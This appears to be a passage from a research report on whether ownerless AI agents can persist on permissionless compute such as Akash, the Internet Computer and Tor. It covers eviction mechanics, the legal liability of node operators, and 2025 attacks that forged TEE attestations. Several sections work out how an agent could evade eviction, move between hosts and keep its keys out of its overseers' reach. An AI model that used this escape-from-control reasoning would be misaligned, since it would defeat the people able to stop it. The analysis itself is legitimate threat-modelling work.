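Wiz did not report who had acted, but the message matches the one that, under DFINITY's code of conduct, visitors to a blocked canister should see. This is further evidence of a gateway block. The canister became unavailable about 76 hours after the Trivy release, so a four-day vote on deleting it could still have been open even if somebody had proposed it as soon as the malware appeared.

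The block did not stop criminals from using canisters. In April, researchers found another worm, which the security companies tracking it called CanisterSprawl, spreading through JavaScript packages and sending stolen data to a canister (The Hacker News, 2026). Its makers could still create their own canister after TeamPCP's was blocked.

### How quickly each party can act

| Service | Who can act | What they do | How fast | Can the tenant move at once? |
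|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, no reclamation window | Provider | Closes its bid | Seconds | Yes, if another provider bids |
| Akash, with a window | Provider | Announces the closure, then closes its bid | One hour to 30 days | Yes, and it can move before the deadline |
| Akash, any lease | Provider | Switches off the machine | Immediately | Yes, but the old lease may keep drawing on the deposit |
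| Phala Cloud | The company running the service | Suspends or deletes the account | Without notice | Only to another service |
| Internet Computer, one machine | Node operator | Switches off the machine | Immediately | It has no need to, because other machines continue |
| Internet Computer, whole network | Token holders | Vote to delete the canister | Usually four days | It can pay for a new canister, but loses any data it had not saved |
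| Internet Computer, web access | Gateway operator | Refuses requests for the canister | As soon as the operator updates its filter | The canister keeps running, but visitors need another gateway |

After a sudden eviction, an ownerless agent could make these moves only if a copy elsewhere had access to its money and memory.

### How many refusals it takes

On Akash, a refusal costs a provider little, and an agent can often get around it cheaply. How often depends on how many other providers could run the same job. Suppose that each provider independently has a 90% chance of refusing a particular agent. With n suitable providers, the chance that at least one accepts is:

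1 − 0.9^n

If all 62 providers on Akash's counter could run the job, the agent would have a 99.9% chance of finding a host. If the job needed A100s, which only seven providers had in August 2026, the chance would be 52%. Both figures assume that the providers have machines available.

They also assume that providers decide separately. If every provider followed the same list and the agent was on it, the chance would be zero in both cases. If half of the 62 followed the list, the agent would have a 96% chance with the other 31. If four of the seven A100 providers followed it, the chance would fall to 27%. A shared list would therefore matter most for an agent that needed scarce hardware.

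Few IPFS operators outside Protocol Labs enforced its denylist, which suggests that many providers would not adopt an optional list. Murty's plan also lets each provider edit the list. Akash could get more providers to use the list by turning the check on by default in the software they install.

Providers could reach the same decision without a list. An agent that sent spam would probably draw complaints at each provider it used, and each would discover the problem for itself. If each provider evicted the agent after a day and recognized it if it tried to return, the agent would be evicted by seven providers in a week and 62 in about two months. An agent that drew no complaints might never be evicted for its conduct.

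Outside pressure could also make many providers refuse a workload at the same time. Spamhaus influenced OpenNIC by blocklisting its members' servers, and it could also blocklist the addresses of Akash providers that hosted a harmful agent. A data center that housed several providers' machines could disconnect all of them.

On the Internet Computer, a node operator who refuses to run a canister loses income and does almost nothing to stop it. Token holders can delete the canister everywhere, but only after a public argument, and its developer can upload the program again for a few dollars. The gateway operator can block access effectively and faster than anyone else. This would most hurt an agent that sold its services to people using ordinary browsers, and would matter much less to one whose customers were programs that could contact the canister directly.

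## The legal exposure of people who run nodes

A node operator can face legal problems over a tenant's conduct when someone complains about it. EU and US law both protect people who carry other people's data without knowing it is illegal. The clearest convictions involve operators who encouraged the misuse, but operators who did not can still face a police search.

### Relays, caches and hosts under EU law

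The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) shields those who carry or store other people's data from liability for that data. The protection depends on what the service does. According to Laketić's *Internet Infrastructure and Content Moderation in the Shadows* (2025), the Act applies to services offered to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based.

A mere conduit transmits data or connects people to a network. It keeps its protection as long as it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it or alter what it contains.

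A caching service keeps temporary copies of material to speed up delivery. Under the text in Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring*, the service must remove a copy or block access to it once it learns that the original source no longer offers the material or that a court or authority has ordered its removal.

A hosting service stores data at a customer's request. Under the rule reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*, a host is not liable if it has no actual knowledge of illegal content or activity, or if it acts quickly once it finds out. A host can lose its protection against claims for damages more easily, because being aware of facts that make the illegality apparent is enough.

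The DSA does not mention Tor, IPFS or Akash, so the categories in this table are inferences.

| Node | Likely category | What could end the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Tor or I2P relay | Mere conduit | Selecting or altering the traffic, or deliberately helping a user break the law |
| Freenet node | Caching or hosting | Learning that a block is illegal and keeping it |
| IPFS gateway | Caching | Learning that the original source or a court has removed the file, and still serving it |
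| Pinning service or Filecoin provider | Hosting | Learning of illegal content and not acting quickly |
| Akash provider | Hosting | Learning of illegal content or activity and not acting quickly |

The classifications in the last two rows are the most certain, because the DSA's introductory recitals, as published by the Council of the European Union, give cloud computing and file storage as examples of hosting. The caching rule fits IPFS awkwardly, since a file with ten hosts has no single original source. Laketić argues that the categories are unclear even for companies in the ordinary domain name system.

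According to the recitals, a host does not lose its protection just because it knows in general that some customers store illegal material. A notice counts as giving the host knowledge only if it is precise and well supported enough for a diligent operator to identify the problem. Governments cannot require providers to monitor everything they carry, and offering encryption or anonymity does not in itself count as helping criminals. But operators lose the protection if they deliberately work with a customer to break the law, or if they advertise the service as suitable for crime.

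Node operators can charge for their services without losing the protection. EU law defines the services it covers as ones "normally provided for remuneration", so the legal position of a paid GPU provider is clearer than that of a volunteer who relays traffic for free.

Even if a provider is blameless and protected from liability, the recitals allow courts and authorities to order it to end an infringement or remove specific content.

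### Knowledge and copyright in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, it would protect a host against most defamation claims over a customer's website. It does not protect against federal criminal charges or copyright claims.

Copyright has a separate safe harbor in the DMCA, the law Nintendo used against the Internet Computer's node operators. To qualify, a service must have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Such a policy would be hard to enforce on a network that lets anyone create a new account.

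A service that fails to qualify is not automatically liable, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, received 163,148 infringement notices from music companies' agents over roughly two years. According to Sony, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

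On 25 March 2026 the court unanimously ruled for Cox. Seven justices held that a provider contributes to a customer's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. The copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service had no other substantial use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the ruling seems to reject a knowledge-based test that appeals courts had used for over 50 years.

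Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the rule too generous. She wrote that it would let an internet provider connect a customer without risking liability, even if the customer openly said that another company had cut them off for years of piracy. The rule would also help a provider who accepted an agent that other providers had evicted for copying films, even if the new provider knew why.

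Charging rent could matter under a separate rule, vicarious liability, which applies when someone can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. An appeals court rejected that claim against Cox because Cox did not profit directly from its customers' piracy, and the Supreme Court left that decision in place. An Akash provider has more control than Cox did, because it can evict a single container, but it charges the same rent whatever the container does.

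*Cox* concerns only copyright. Sotomayor's opinion summarizes the general US law on helping someone commit other wrongs. The helper must intend the wrongdoing to succeed, but courts can sometimes infer that intent from what the helper knew. Someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person could be liable without wanting anyone shot. But in 2025 the court rejected Mexico's case against gun manufacturers who knew that some dealers sold illegally, because Mexico had not identified specific illegal sales.

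By that reasoning, a provider has little to fear from merely knowing that criminals sometimes rent GPUs, but its legal risk is much greater if it keeps renting to a particular tenant after receiving proof that the tenant is emptying people's bank accounts.

### Police and Tor exit operators

An ordinary website sees only the IP address of the last relay on a Tor user's circuit, called an exit relay, so police investigating the user may go to that relay's operator first. Operators of other relays have less reason to worry, because their addresses don't appear in the website's logs. Traffic to onion services never passes through an exit relay.

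On 28 November 2012, Austrian police searched the home of William Weber, an IT administrator in Graz who ran Tor exit relays. They had traced access to child abuse material to his IP address. Weber said they took 20 computers and other devices and about 100 terabytes of storage, according to iTnews' *Tor exit node operator raided by police*. On 30 June 2014, a Graz court sentenced him to three months in prison with three years' probation for helping to distribute the material.

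According to *Austrian Court Sentenced a Tor Exit Node Operator* (2014), running a Tor exit relay would not have been enough to convict Weber, because the offense required at least indirect intent. The court cited chat messages in which Weber told someone that they could host child abuse material on Weber's servers and recommended Tor for the purpose. Weber confirmed the messages were real but said they were out of context. Another relay operator in Graz, quoted in Btfsplk's *Tor Exit Operator convicted in Austrian lower court* (2014), wrote that running an exit relay was legal in Austria.

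Weber decided not to appeal because of the legal fees, so no higher court considered the case. It is unclear whether the Graz court discussed the EU's protection for mere conduits, which an older directive already provided. That protection had the same exception for deliberate collaboration, and the chat messages may have been enough to trigger it. *Austrian Court Sentenced a Tor Exit Node Operator* describes a greater concern about countries that criminalize political speech, where a court could use similar reasoning against relay operators.

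In April 2017, Russian authorities arrested Dmitry Bogatov, a mathematics teacher in Moscow, over posts calling for violence at a protest. The posts had come from the address of his exit relay. He spent months in jail and then under house arrest before the authorities dropped the case in 2018. In August 2024, German police searched the registered address of Artikel 5, an association that ran exit relays.

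These exit relay operators had no customer to remove and no file to delete. An operator can block connections to certain addresses, but usually learns of a crime only after the traffic has passed through the relay. The main risk for a careful operator is therefore a search or an arrest, which can do serious harm even without a conviction.

### Tornado Cash and Samourai Wallet

Cryptocurrency services also have to follow financial law. In August 2022 the US Treasury put the mixing service Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The list included the addresses of smart contracts that nobody could change or switch off. RPC providers including Infura and Alchemy then refused requests for those contracts, which kept running on Ethereum.

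In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Treasury* that the Treasury Department had exceeded its authority in sanctioning Tornado Cash, because immutable smart contracts are not "property" that it can sanction. Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

An ownerless agent could not easily rely on the Tornado Cash ruling. Nobody could own those contracts in the usual sense, because nobody could stop other people from using them. But an agent on a rented GPU depends on a machine that someone owns. Whoever holds the private key controls the agent's tokens, and Treasury can still add an ordinary wallet's address to its sanctions list.

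The ruling also did not end the criminal case against Roman Storm, who helped create Tornado Cash. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on a charge of unlicensed money transmission but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. The conviction carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a lobbying group that supports Storm. The unresolved charges carry up to 40 years.

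Storm asked the judge for an acquittal in September 2025. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported in August that the judge had heard arguments in April 2026 but had not ruled when she postponed the retrial to 26 April 2027. Storm's lawyers have pointed to *Cox*, which may help them argue that misuse by customers does not prove intent, but Storm is not charged under copyright law.

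Tornado Cash also had paid operators called relayers, who helped users withdraw funds without revealing their addresses. Court documents show that Chainalysis, which helped the government build its case, earned fees as a relayer in 2022. Storm calls this a double standard. According to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, a prosecutor implied at the April hearing that anyone whose funds Tornado Cash had mixed with criminal money might also be liable. The remark was not a ruling, but it would alarm anyone running a node that handles strangers' money.

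The evidence of intent was stronger against the founders of Samourai Wallet, another mixing service. According to the IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025), William Hill recommended the service on a criminal forum to someone who wanted to "clean dirty BTC". Keonne Rodriguez described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin" and publicly invited hackers to send their stolen funds through Samourai.

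A judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison on 6 November 2025 and Hill to four years on 19 November. Each also received a $250,000 fine, and together they forfeited about $6.4 million, the total fees Samourai had earned. Hill had pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Mixer Co-Founder Gets Four Years in Money-Laundering Case* (2025).

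Of the more than $2 billion that moved through Samourai, the government traced about $237 million to crime. If those figures are complete, at least 88% of the money did not come from crime. In a copyright case, that much legitimate use would help show that Samourai's founders had not designed the service for crime. It did not protect them in this case, because they had promoted the service to criminals and knew it was moving criminal money.

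### How much fear changes what operators do

Fear of liability can lead the people who run a network to refuse workloads that its protocol accepts. OpenNIC's volunteers dropped support for .bit names partly because they worried that police would hold them responsible for child abuse sites, and DFINITY warned that legal notices could drive node operators away from the Internet Computer. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, Perkins Coie expects most providers to keep following the DMCA's requirements for extra protection, even after *Cox*. Operators who can't afford a lawyer may be more cautious than the law requires.

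A provider's caution also depends on how much it earns from the tenant. Ignoring electricity and other costs, keeping a suspicious tenant for another month pays only if:

probability of legal trouble × cost of that trouble < month's rent

If a provider risked legal costs like eth.limo's $240,000, a month's rent of $263 for an RTX 4090 on Akash would justify only about a 0.11% chance of incurring them. A month's rent of $15,943 for eight H100s would justify about a 6.6% chance. A provider that could quickly find another tenant would have even less reason to take the risk.

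Volunteers who relay traffic or store encrypted blocks are harder to deter with legal threats. They don't know what they are carrying, and the law generally protects them for that reason. Tor still had nearly 8,000 relays a decade after Weber's conviction, although many of these never connect to an ordinary website and so are less risky to run. The US cases against Freenet users concerned people who had requested illegal files, not people who had only stored or relayed the blocks.

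Being in another country gives operators limited protection. The United States had Hill arrested in Portugal and extradited in July 2024. Authorities in Iceland helped seize Samourai's servers and domain, according to The Record's *Samourai Wallet crypto mixer founders sentenced*. But that was a major investigation into hundreds of millions of dollars, and a government is unlikely to do as much over one GPU provider that hosted an agent for a week.

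Qu and colleagues doubt that liability will prevent agents without owners, because it assumes an identifiable owner who remains responsible, and because people acting out of ideology or malice may ignore the legal risk. Their argument is good for the people who launch agents but weaker for the providers that agents depend on, since a provider still has a machine, an internet connection and usually a business to lose after the person who launched the agent has disappeared. Liability is likely to restrict the supply of GPUs more than the supply of relays, because a GPU provider knows which customer is using which machine and can evict that customer alone.

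### Telling a provider about an ownerless agent

Suppose someone tells an Akash provider in Germany that one of its machines is running an agent without an owner. That message alone would probably not end the provider's protection from liability under the DSA, because a host's duty to act begins when it knows of illegal content or activity, and the message doesn't identify any. The provider could still choose to evict the agent.

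A provider could lose its protection if it did nothing after receiving a more specific notice, for example one that identified the lease or IP address and included copies of phishing emails sent from it, with the times they were sent. Acting quickly would probably mean blocking the agent's outgoing mail or ending the lease, since removing a single web page would not stop the emails.

An agent without an owner also fits poorly into laws written for human customers. The DSA protects a host from liability for information provided by a "recipient of the service", which it defines as a natural or legal person. Section 230 protects a service for information that another "person or entity" created. A court might treat whoever launched the agent as the customer, even if that person had vanished. If the court found no customer, the provider might not be able to claim either protection. According to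 the DSA's recitals, however, losing its protection does not make a provider liable, since a claimant still has to show that the provider broke some other law.

Companies that sell a model's answers could be more exposed than those that rent out bare machines. Under the DSA, a provider loses protection if its active role gives it knowledge of the information or control over it. A company selling answers runs the model and may be able to read the request and the answer, while an Akash provider supplies hardware for software the tenant chose.

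Someone harmed by an ownerless agent would have reason to sue the provider, who might be the only identifiable party with money. Qu and colleagues note that courts currently look to an AI system's developers, deployers or operators when assigning liability. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the developers of a chatbot. But the developer of an open-weight model may have had no contact with the agent, and the deployer may be anonymous.

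Qu and colleagues suggest giving agents without owners a limited legal status, so that a court could fine an agent, order it to stop or require it to carry insurance. They warn that full legal personhood could let people blame an agent for harm they had arranged. So they would also let authorities freeze an agent's funds, and would keep some liability for anyone who "materially enable[s] or benefit[s] from deployment", especially if required safeguards were missing. That could include a provider who had accepted rent from the agent. Such a law would give providers a stronger reason to check who their tenants were, which would make a permissionless market harder to operate.

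Some recent US bills would reduce the legal risk for people who write software. Crypto Valley Journal reports that the House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill, by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, and that a bipartisan bill to protect developers from prosecution followed in February 2026. This protection would help someone who published an agent's code, but not necessarily a provider who kept the agent running after a specific complaint.

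Under existing law, a complainant would have to start again each time the agent moved, because one provider's knowledge does not count against the next. If each notice took five days to prepare and each provider took one day to act, an agent that moved through all 62 providers on Akash's counter could keep running for 372 days. A complainant who reused the same evidence could act faster, but would still have to find each new host and show that it was running the same agent.

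## Confidential computing on machines owned by strangers, 2024 to 2026

The owner of a rented machine can evict an agent, and if the agent keeps its wallet's private key on the machine, the owner can also copy the key and take the money. Chip makers designed trusted execution environments (TEEs) to keep a machine's owner out of its tenants' memory, and they call this use confidential computing. Spore.fun, an experiment covered in the next section, ran agents in TEEs.

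In 2025 researchers broke confidential computing on current Intel servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access to the server, which its owner always has.

### How a TEE proves what it is running

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that with a TEE, one company runs the processor, another secures it, and the customer controls the data. For an agent on a rented server, a small hosting business might run the processor and Intel might secure it.

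The processor encrypts whatever the protected software writes to memory, using a key that stays inside the chip, so an owner who inspects the memory sees only scrambled data. Intel's older technology, SGX, usually protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, one of several separate computers that software can create on one server. Intel will drop SGX in favor of TDX after a coming generation of server chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

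A remote customer needs proof of which software the machine is running, and encryption doesn't provide it. When the protected software starts, the processor computes a hash of it, called a measurement, which changes if even one line of the program changes. The hardware then produces an attestation, a report containing the measurement and the hardware's firmware version, signed with a key unique to that machine. A certificate from the chip maker confirms that the key belongs to a genuine processor.

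Before sending the software a secret, the customer checks the signature, the certificate and the measurement. If all three are correct, the customer encrypts the secret so that only the attested software can read it. This protection depends on the signing key staying secret, because anyone who obtains a copy can sign a false report that a program is running inside a TEE.

An AI model needs the same protection on the GPU. Nvidia's H100 and later data-center cards have a confidential mode, in which the GPU issues its own attestation and encrypts data passing between it and the protected virtual machine. A customer has to check both the GPU's attestation and the virtual machine's, and confirm that they come from the same computer. Nvidia has not published full specifications, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructed the design from scattered sources.

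Gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 lack this mode. An agent that could run its model on a 4090 for $263 a month would need at least an H100 to protect the model, and an H100 costs about $1,993 a month at Akash's ordinary price. The other drawbacks of confidential computing are shrinking. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), an industry group's account of its conference, forecast that the penalties in price, speed and complexity would disappear during the year.

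### A key that nobody can copy

A developer who creates a wallet for an agent knows the wallet's private key. In a TEE, the agent's program can generate the private key after it starts and put the matching public key in its attestation, so anyone can check that the wallet belongs to that program. If the program has no function that reveals the private key, neither the host nor the developer can read it. The developer must also give up the power to update the program, because a new version could send the key out.

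Restarting is harder because protected memory is erased when the power goes off, so the agent has to save an encrypted copy of its key. If only the original processor can decrypt the copy, the key is lost when the provider evicts the agent or throws the machine away.

The alternative is a key-management service, which runs in its own TEEs and releases the key to any machine whose attestation passes. Phala's open-source software, dstack, provides what the Confidential Computing Consortium (2025) calls "zero-trust key management". With such a service, an agent could recover its key after an eviction, but it would depend on whoever runs the service and whoever decides which measurements it accepts. Whoever decides on measurements could approve a program that gives the key away.

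### What researchers forged in 2025

On 30 September 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack on SGX in older Intel servers. It required physical access and less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes and could then forge attestations that Intel's verification software accepted.

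*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, lists four blockchain networks on which the attack was demonstrated: Secret, Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE. The attackers joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation and received the seed that protects the network's data.

Four weeks later, on 28 October, members of the same group disclosed TEE.fail, which extended the attack to TDX and took about 15 minutes. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server chips and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. One forged report contained a nonsensical measurement and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

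Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, and say that hobbyists could build theirs.

The results differed by chip maker.

| Technology | What the researchers obtained | What that allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | The machine's attestation signing key | Signing a report for any software, protected or not |
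| AMD SEV-SNP | A signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine | Signing as that program |
| Nvidia confidential computing | Use of a genuine attestation from another computer's GPU | Passing Nvidia's check while running the work without protection |

The AMD result is narrower than the Intel one because it exposed a tenant's secret, not the key used to attest every tenant. That would still be enough to empty an agent's wallet. The Nvidia attack did not require breaking the GPU. The forged Intel report made an unprotected computer look protected, and the borrowed GPU report then appeared to belong to it.

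Chuang and colleagues tried the attack on services that people were using. One was BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum and handles millions of dollars a month. Using a copy outside the live service, they showed that a dishonest operator could read BuilderNet's secret settings and profit from users' pending transactions without anyone noticing. They also broke the protection for every application that relied on dstack, including a program for chatting with a language model.

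Secret's nodes all share one master key. This time the researchers took a node's private key from its protected memory and used it to get the master key, without forging an attestation. A network like Secret could therefore tighten its checks on new members and still lose its master key to an existing member.

### Why no update fixes it

Intel and AMD both say they did not design these products to resist physical attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan any mitigation. Intel said TEE.fail did not change its earlier position. Both companies assume that a server TEE is in a data center whose operator controls physical access to the machine.

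The assumption is reasonable for a bank that rents from Microsoft. But *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out that attestation certifies what code is running and gives no evidence of where, so a report from a guarded data center looks the same as one from a basement.

The weakness is in the circuits that encrypt memory, which Intel has told the researchers it cannot change with an update. Intel's older PC chips had stronger protection, but for at most 512 megabytes of memory. The server design covers up to a terabyte, and Chuang and colleagues say Intel gave up some safeguards to make that possible. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a way for organizations to vouch for machines with different makers' TEEs, also says that a real fix requires new hardware. Servers already in use will have the flaw until their owners replace them.

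*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) described another cheap device that someone can install in minutes. It interferes with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD servers, and on Intel servers it can also forge attestations. It is harder to notice than the earlier equipment because it doesn't slow the memory down.

Some attacks on AMD processors don't require opening the case. *Mior* (2026) showed that a server's owner can use a malicious hypervisor to read and alter protected memory or forge valid attestations. *SKYFALL* also extracted data from protected virtual machines using only software. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with updates, and customers can refuse machines whose attestations show old firmware. That check is less useful if the attacker has the secret behind the attestation keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted this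 secret from AMD's older Milan server processors.

A customer could also verify a genuine TEE and then unknowingly send encrypted data to a compromised machine, according to research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and reported in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. An agent that sent its key to a new copy of itself would face the same risk.

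### A stranger's server

An agent would most want a TEE to protect it from anonymous providers, but they can defeat one most easily because they keep the server in their own building and can spend as long as they like attacking it. An attacker targeting a large cloud company's servers would have to get past armed guards and biometric locks.

Whether an attack is worthwhile for a provider depends on how much its tenants hold. The same $1,000 of equipment works on more than one tenant, so a provider hosting 20 agents with $100 each could take twice what it spent, not counting its time. The provider can't see the wallets' keys, but balances are public on most blockchains, and an agent that publishes an attestation for its wallet reveals which one it owns.

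Keeping copies on several machines protects an agent against eviction but exposes its secrets to more people. Suppose that each host independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest and able to extract the key. With n complete copies, the chance that at least one host takes it is:

1 − 0.95^n

That is 5% for one copy, 23% for five and 64% for 20. The Ritual engineer's essay describes the same conflict in general terms. More operators make a wrong answer easier to catch, since one honest operator can notice the difference, but each operator that holds a secret could also leak it.

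An agent could instead split its key among five machines so that signing a payment requires any three of them. The chance of theft would fall to about 0.1%, and the agent could lose two machines without losing its money. But this works only if the hosts are independent. On a network that never checks identities, one person could be renting out all five machines under different names.

WireTap recommended that networks stop letting arbitrary machines join as trusted nodes. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, every network that published a response to the two attacks either already controlled who could join or added controls afterward. Secret now admits machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud without individual approval, because Microsoft signs a statement that they are its own. Anyone else must be on an approved list or be admitted by a vote. The essay calls this a partial return to open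 membership, though all the machines admitted automatically depend on Microsoft.

### Finding someone to vouch for the machine

Intel's main remedy is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Intel machines already include an identity number in their attestations. The owner, or a company acting for the owner, signs a POE linking this number to a name, preferably a web domain, and a customer's software checks that the number matches the one in the attestation. An attacker's own server might produce a convincing attestation, but it would have no POE from a trusted company.

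*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026 draft) specifies the format but not whose signatures customers should trust. A person with one server at home could presumably sign a statement for it, but a customer who had never heard of that person would learn nothing useful from the signature.

The statement also doesn't show where the machine is now. It is valid for five years by default, and the draft has no built-in way to cancel a single statement. An issuer can revoke its signing certificate, but that cancels every statement that depends on it. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest data center could let someone take an endorsed server away, and the server would still pass the check. Resetting the server would give it a new identity number and make the old statement useless, but someone has to do that before it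 leaves.

Flashbots, a company that develops software for Ethereum's block builders, has a more thorough alternative called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It links the attestation to a second security chip in the same server and can also check the hypervisor, which POE does not do. However, DCEA requires much closer integration with the provider's equipment. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes a prototype on Google Cloud and says that some providers may not want to expose the chip.

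Researchers use "Proof of Cloud" as a general term for evidence that a machine is in a known provider's data center. A group of companies called the Proof of Cloud Alliance is using human inspectors to build a public register of such machines. *Proof of Cloud*, by member company iExec, compares an entry to a car's identification number. Several members must approve each machine. zkVerify (2025), another member, described the first inspection, which covered five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. At that rate, a thousand machines would take 200 inspections.

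| Remedy | Who vouches for the machine | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | Its owner, or a company acting for the owner | Draft format published; first tool extracts identity numbers |
| DCEA | The data center operator and the chip maker | Prototype |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several alliance members, after an inspection | Small first group of machines inspected |
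| Statements from Azure or AWS | The cloud company | In use, but tied to that company's machines |
| Hardware that resists its own owner | Nobody, if it works | Research |

*Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced the first version of the company's tool, which reads the identity numbers an owner would need to sign. The Ritual engineer found no equivalent plan for AMD's processors.

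The last row of the table would suit an anonymous provider best. One project is developing chips that regenerate their keys from tiny physical variations in the silicon, so that probing tends to destroy the key. Developing this feature alone is a four-year program. Darkbloom, an Eigen Labs project, already runs models on people's Macs. It tries to keep the owners from seeing the work, but it relies on Apple's operating system for this and doesn't encrypt memory. Eigen Labs also runs the server that coordinates the machines.

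The remedies closest to practical use require a named operator. Flashbots regards this as an advantage because the cloud company becomes a "named, accountable participant" rather than an unstated assumption. An ownerless agent would have better evidence that its host can't read its key, but anyone who wanted to stop the agent would know which company to contact.

### Blind hosts and powerless hosts

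A working TEE stops the host from reading the agent's memory, but the host still controls the building, the power and the network.

| What the host can do | Ordinary rented machine | Working TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's prompts, memory and keys | Yes | No |
| Alter the running program | Yes | No |
| See when the agent sends data, how much and to which addresses | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the agent's disk or restore an old copy | Yes | Yes |
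| Disconnect the agent or switch it off | Yes | Yes |

A host could restore an old copy of the disk and make the agent resume with last month's memory. Encryption wouldn't reveal this, because the old copy is genuine. The agent could guard against it by recording each save on a blockchain, but it would have to reach the blockchain through the host's network.

Phala can suspend an account even though it does not access the data inside its TEEs. If Phala switched off a machine whose memory held an agent's only key, no one could ever move the money in the agent's wallet.

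The host's inability to see what its machine is running would affect police work more. The FBI found the administrator of Playpen partly by copying the site's server and reading its logs. A copy of a protected machine's disk would be unreadable, and unplugging the machine to seize it would erase its memory. Investigators might still get the agent's secrets from a key-management service, either by serving its operators with a court order or by presenting a forged attestation. They could also trace the payments for the machine, which the TEE does not hide.

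### What a blind host knows after a complaint

An ordinary host might learn of illegal activity by looking through a tenant's files, and would then have a duty to act under EU law. A host that cannot read those files would have to rely on complaints and on what it could see from outside, so the quality of the complaint would matter more.

Some complaints would be easy to check. If a bank reported an attack from a certain address at a certain time, the host could look at its network records, find the virtual machine responsible and stop only that machine. Finding the machine would be harder if many tenants shared one address, or if the agent sent its traffic through Tor. An agent that wrote fraudulent letters for customers might leave no useful trace on the network.

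Attestation could help in a limited way. A host could ask tenants for their measurements and admit only approved programs. Banning measurements would work badly because a trivial edit to a program changes its measurement, just as editing a file on IPFS changes its identifier. But an agent that used its attestation to win customers' trust would have a reason to keep the same measurement when it changed hosts, and complainants could then use that measurement to recognize it.

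A measurement shows which program started, but an agent's conduct depends largely on what it reads afterward. At the Confidential Computing Consortium's 2026 summit, Intel's Raghu Yeluri warned that an agent can run the right code and still go wrong because of text that enters its working memory. A host that had approved a standard agent program would not know whether the agent was doing harmless work, such as translating recipes, or planning a theft.

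Secrecy might therefore make some evictions more likely. An ordinary provider that receives a plausible but false complaint about an agent might look at the agent's files, decide that the complaint is wrong and keep hosting the agent. A provider that can't read the files couldn't check the complaint that way, and might decide that the rent isn't worth the legal risk.

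## AI agents placed on permissionless infrastructure, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, several projects have given AI agents their own wallets, social media accounts and rented servers, sometimes running the agents inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) so that nobody could take back control. In the best-documented project, Spore.fun, one agent still had about $114,000 after nearly five months, but its money came from speculators, and it ran on servers belonging to the company that had created it. The few published accounts of later projects contain little evidence that agents can cover their own costs.

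### Accounts that no person could log in to

Truth Terminal, a chatbot by the artist Andy Ayrey, began posting on X in June 2024. Its posts persuaded the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to send it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and GOAT, a token associated with the chatbot, later reached a total value of $1 billion. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) says that fans launched GOAT, while *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) says that the chatbot issued it.

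According to the AI developer Nous Research, the chatbot Truth Terminal still needed people to post its replies or manage its passwords, and its creator, Andy Ayrey, held the keys to its X account and wallet. Followers could not tell whether a given post or payment came from the model or from a person. Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to own the chatbot's assets, with trustees to guide its development.

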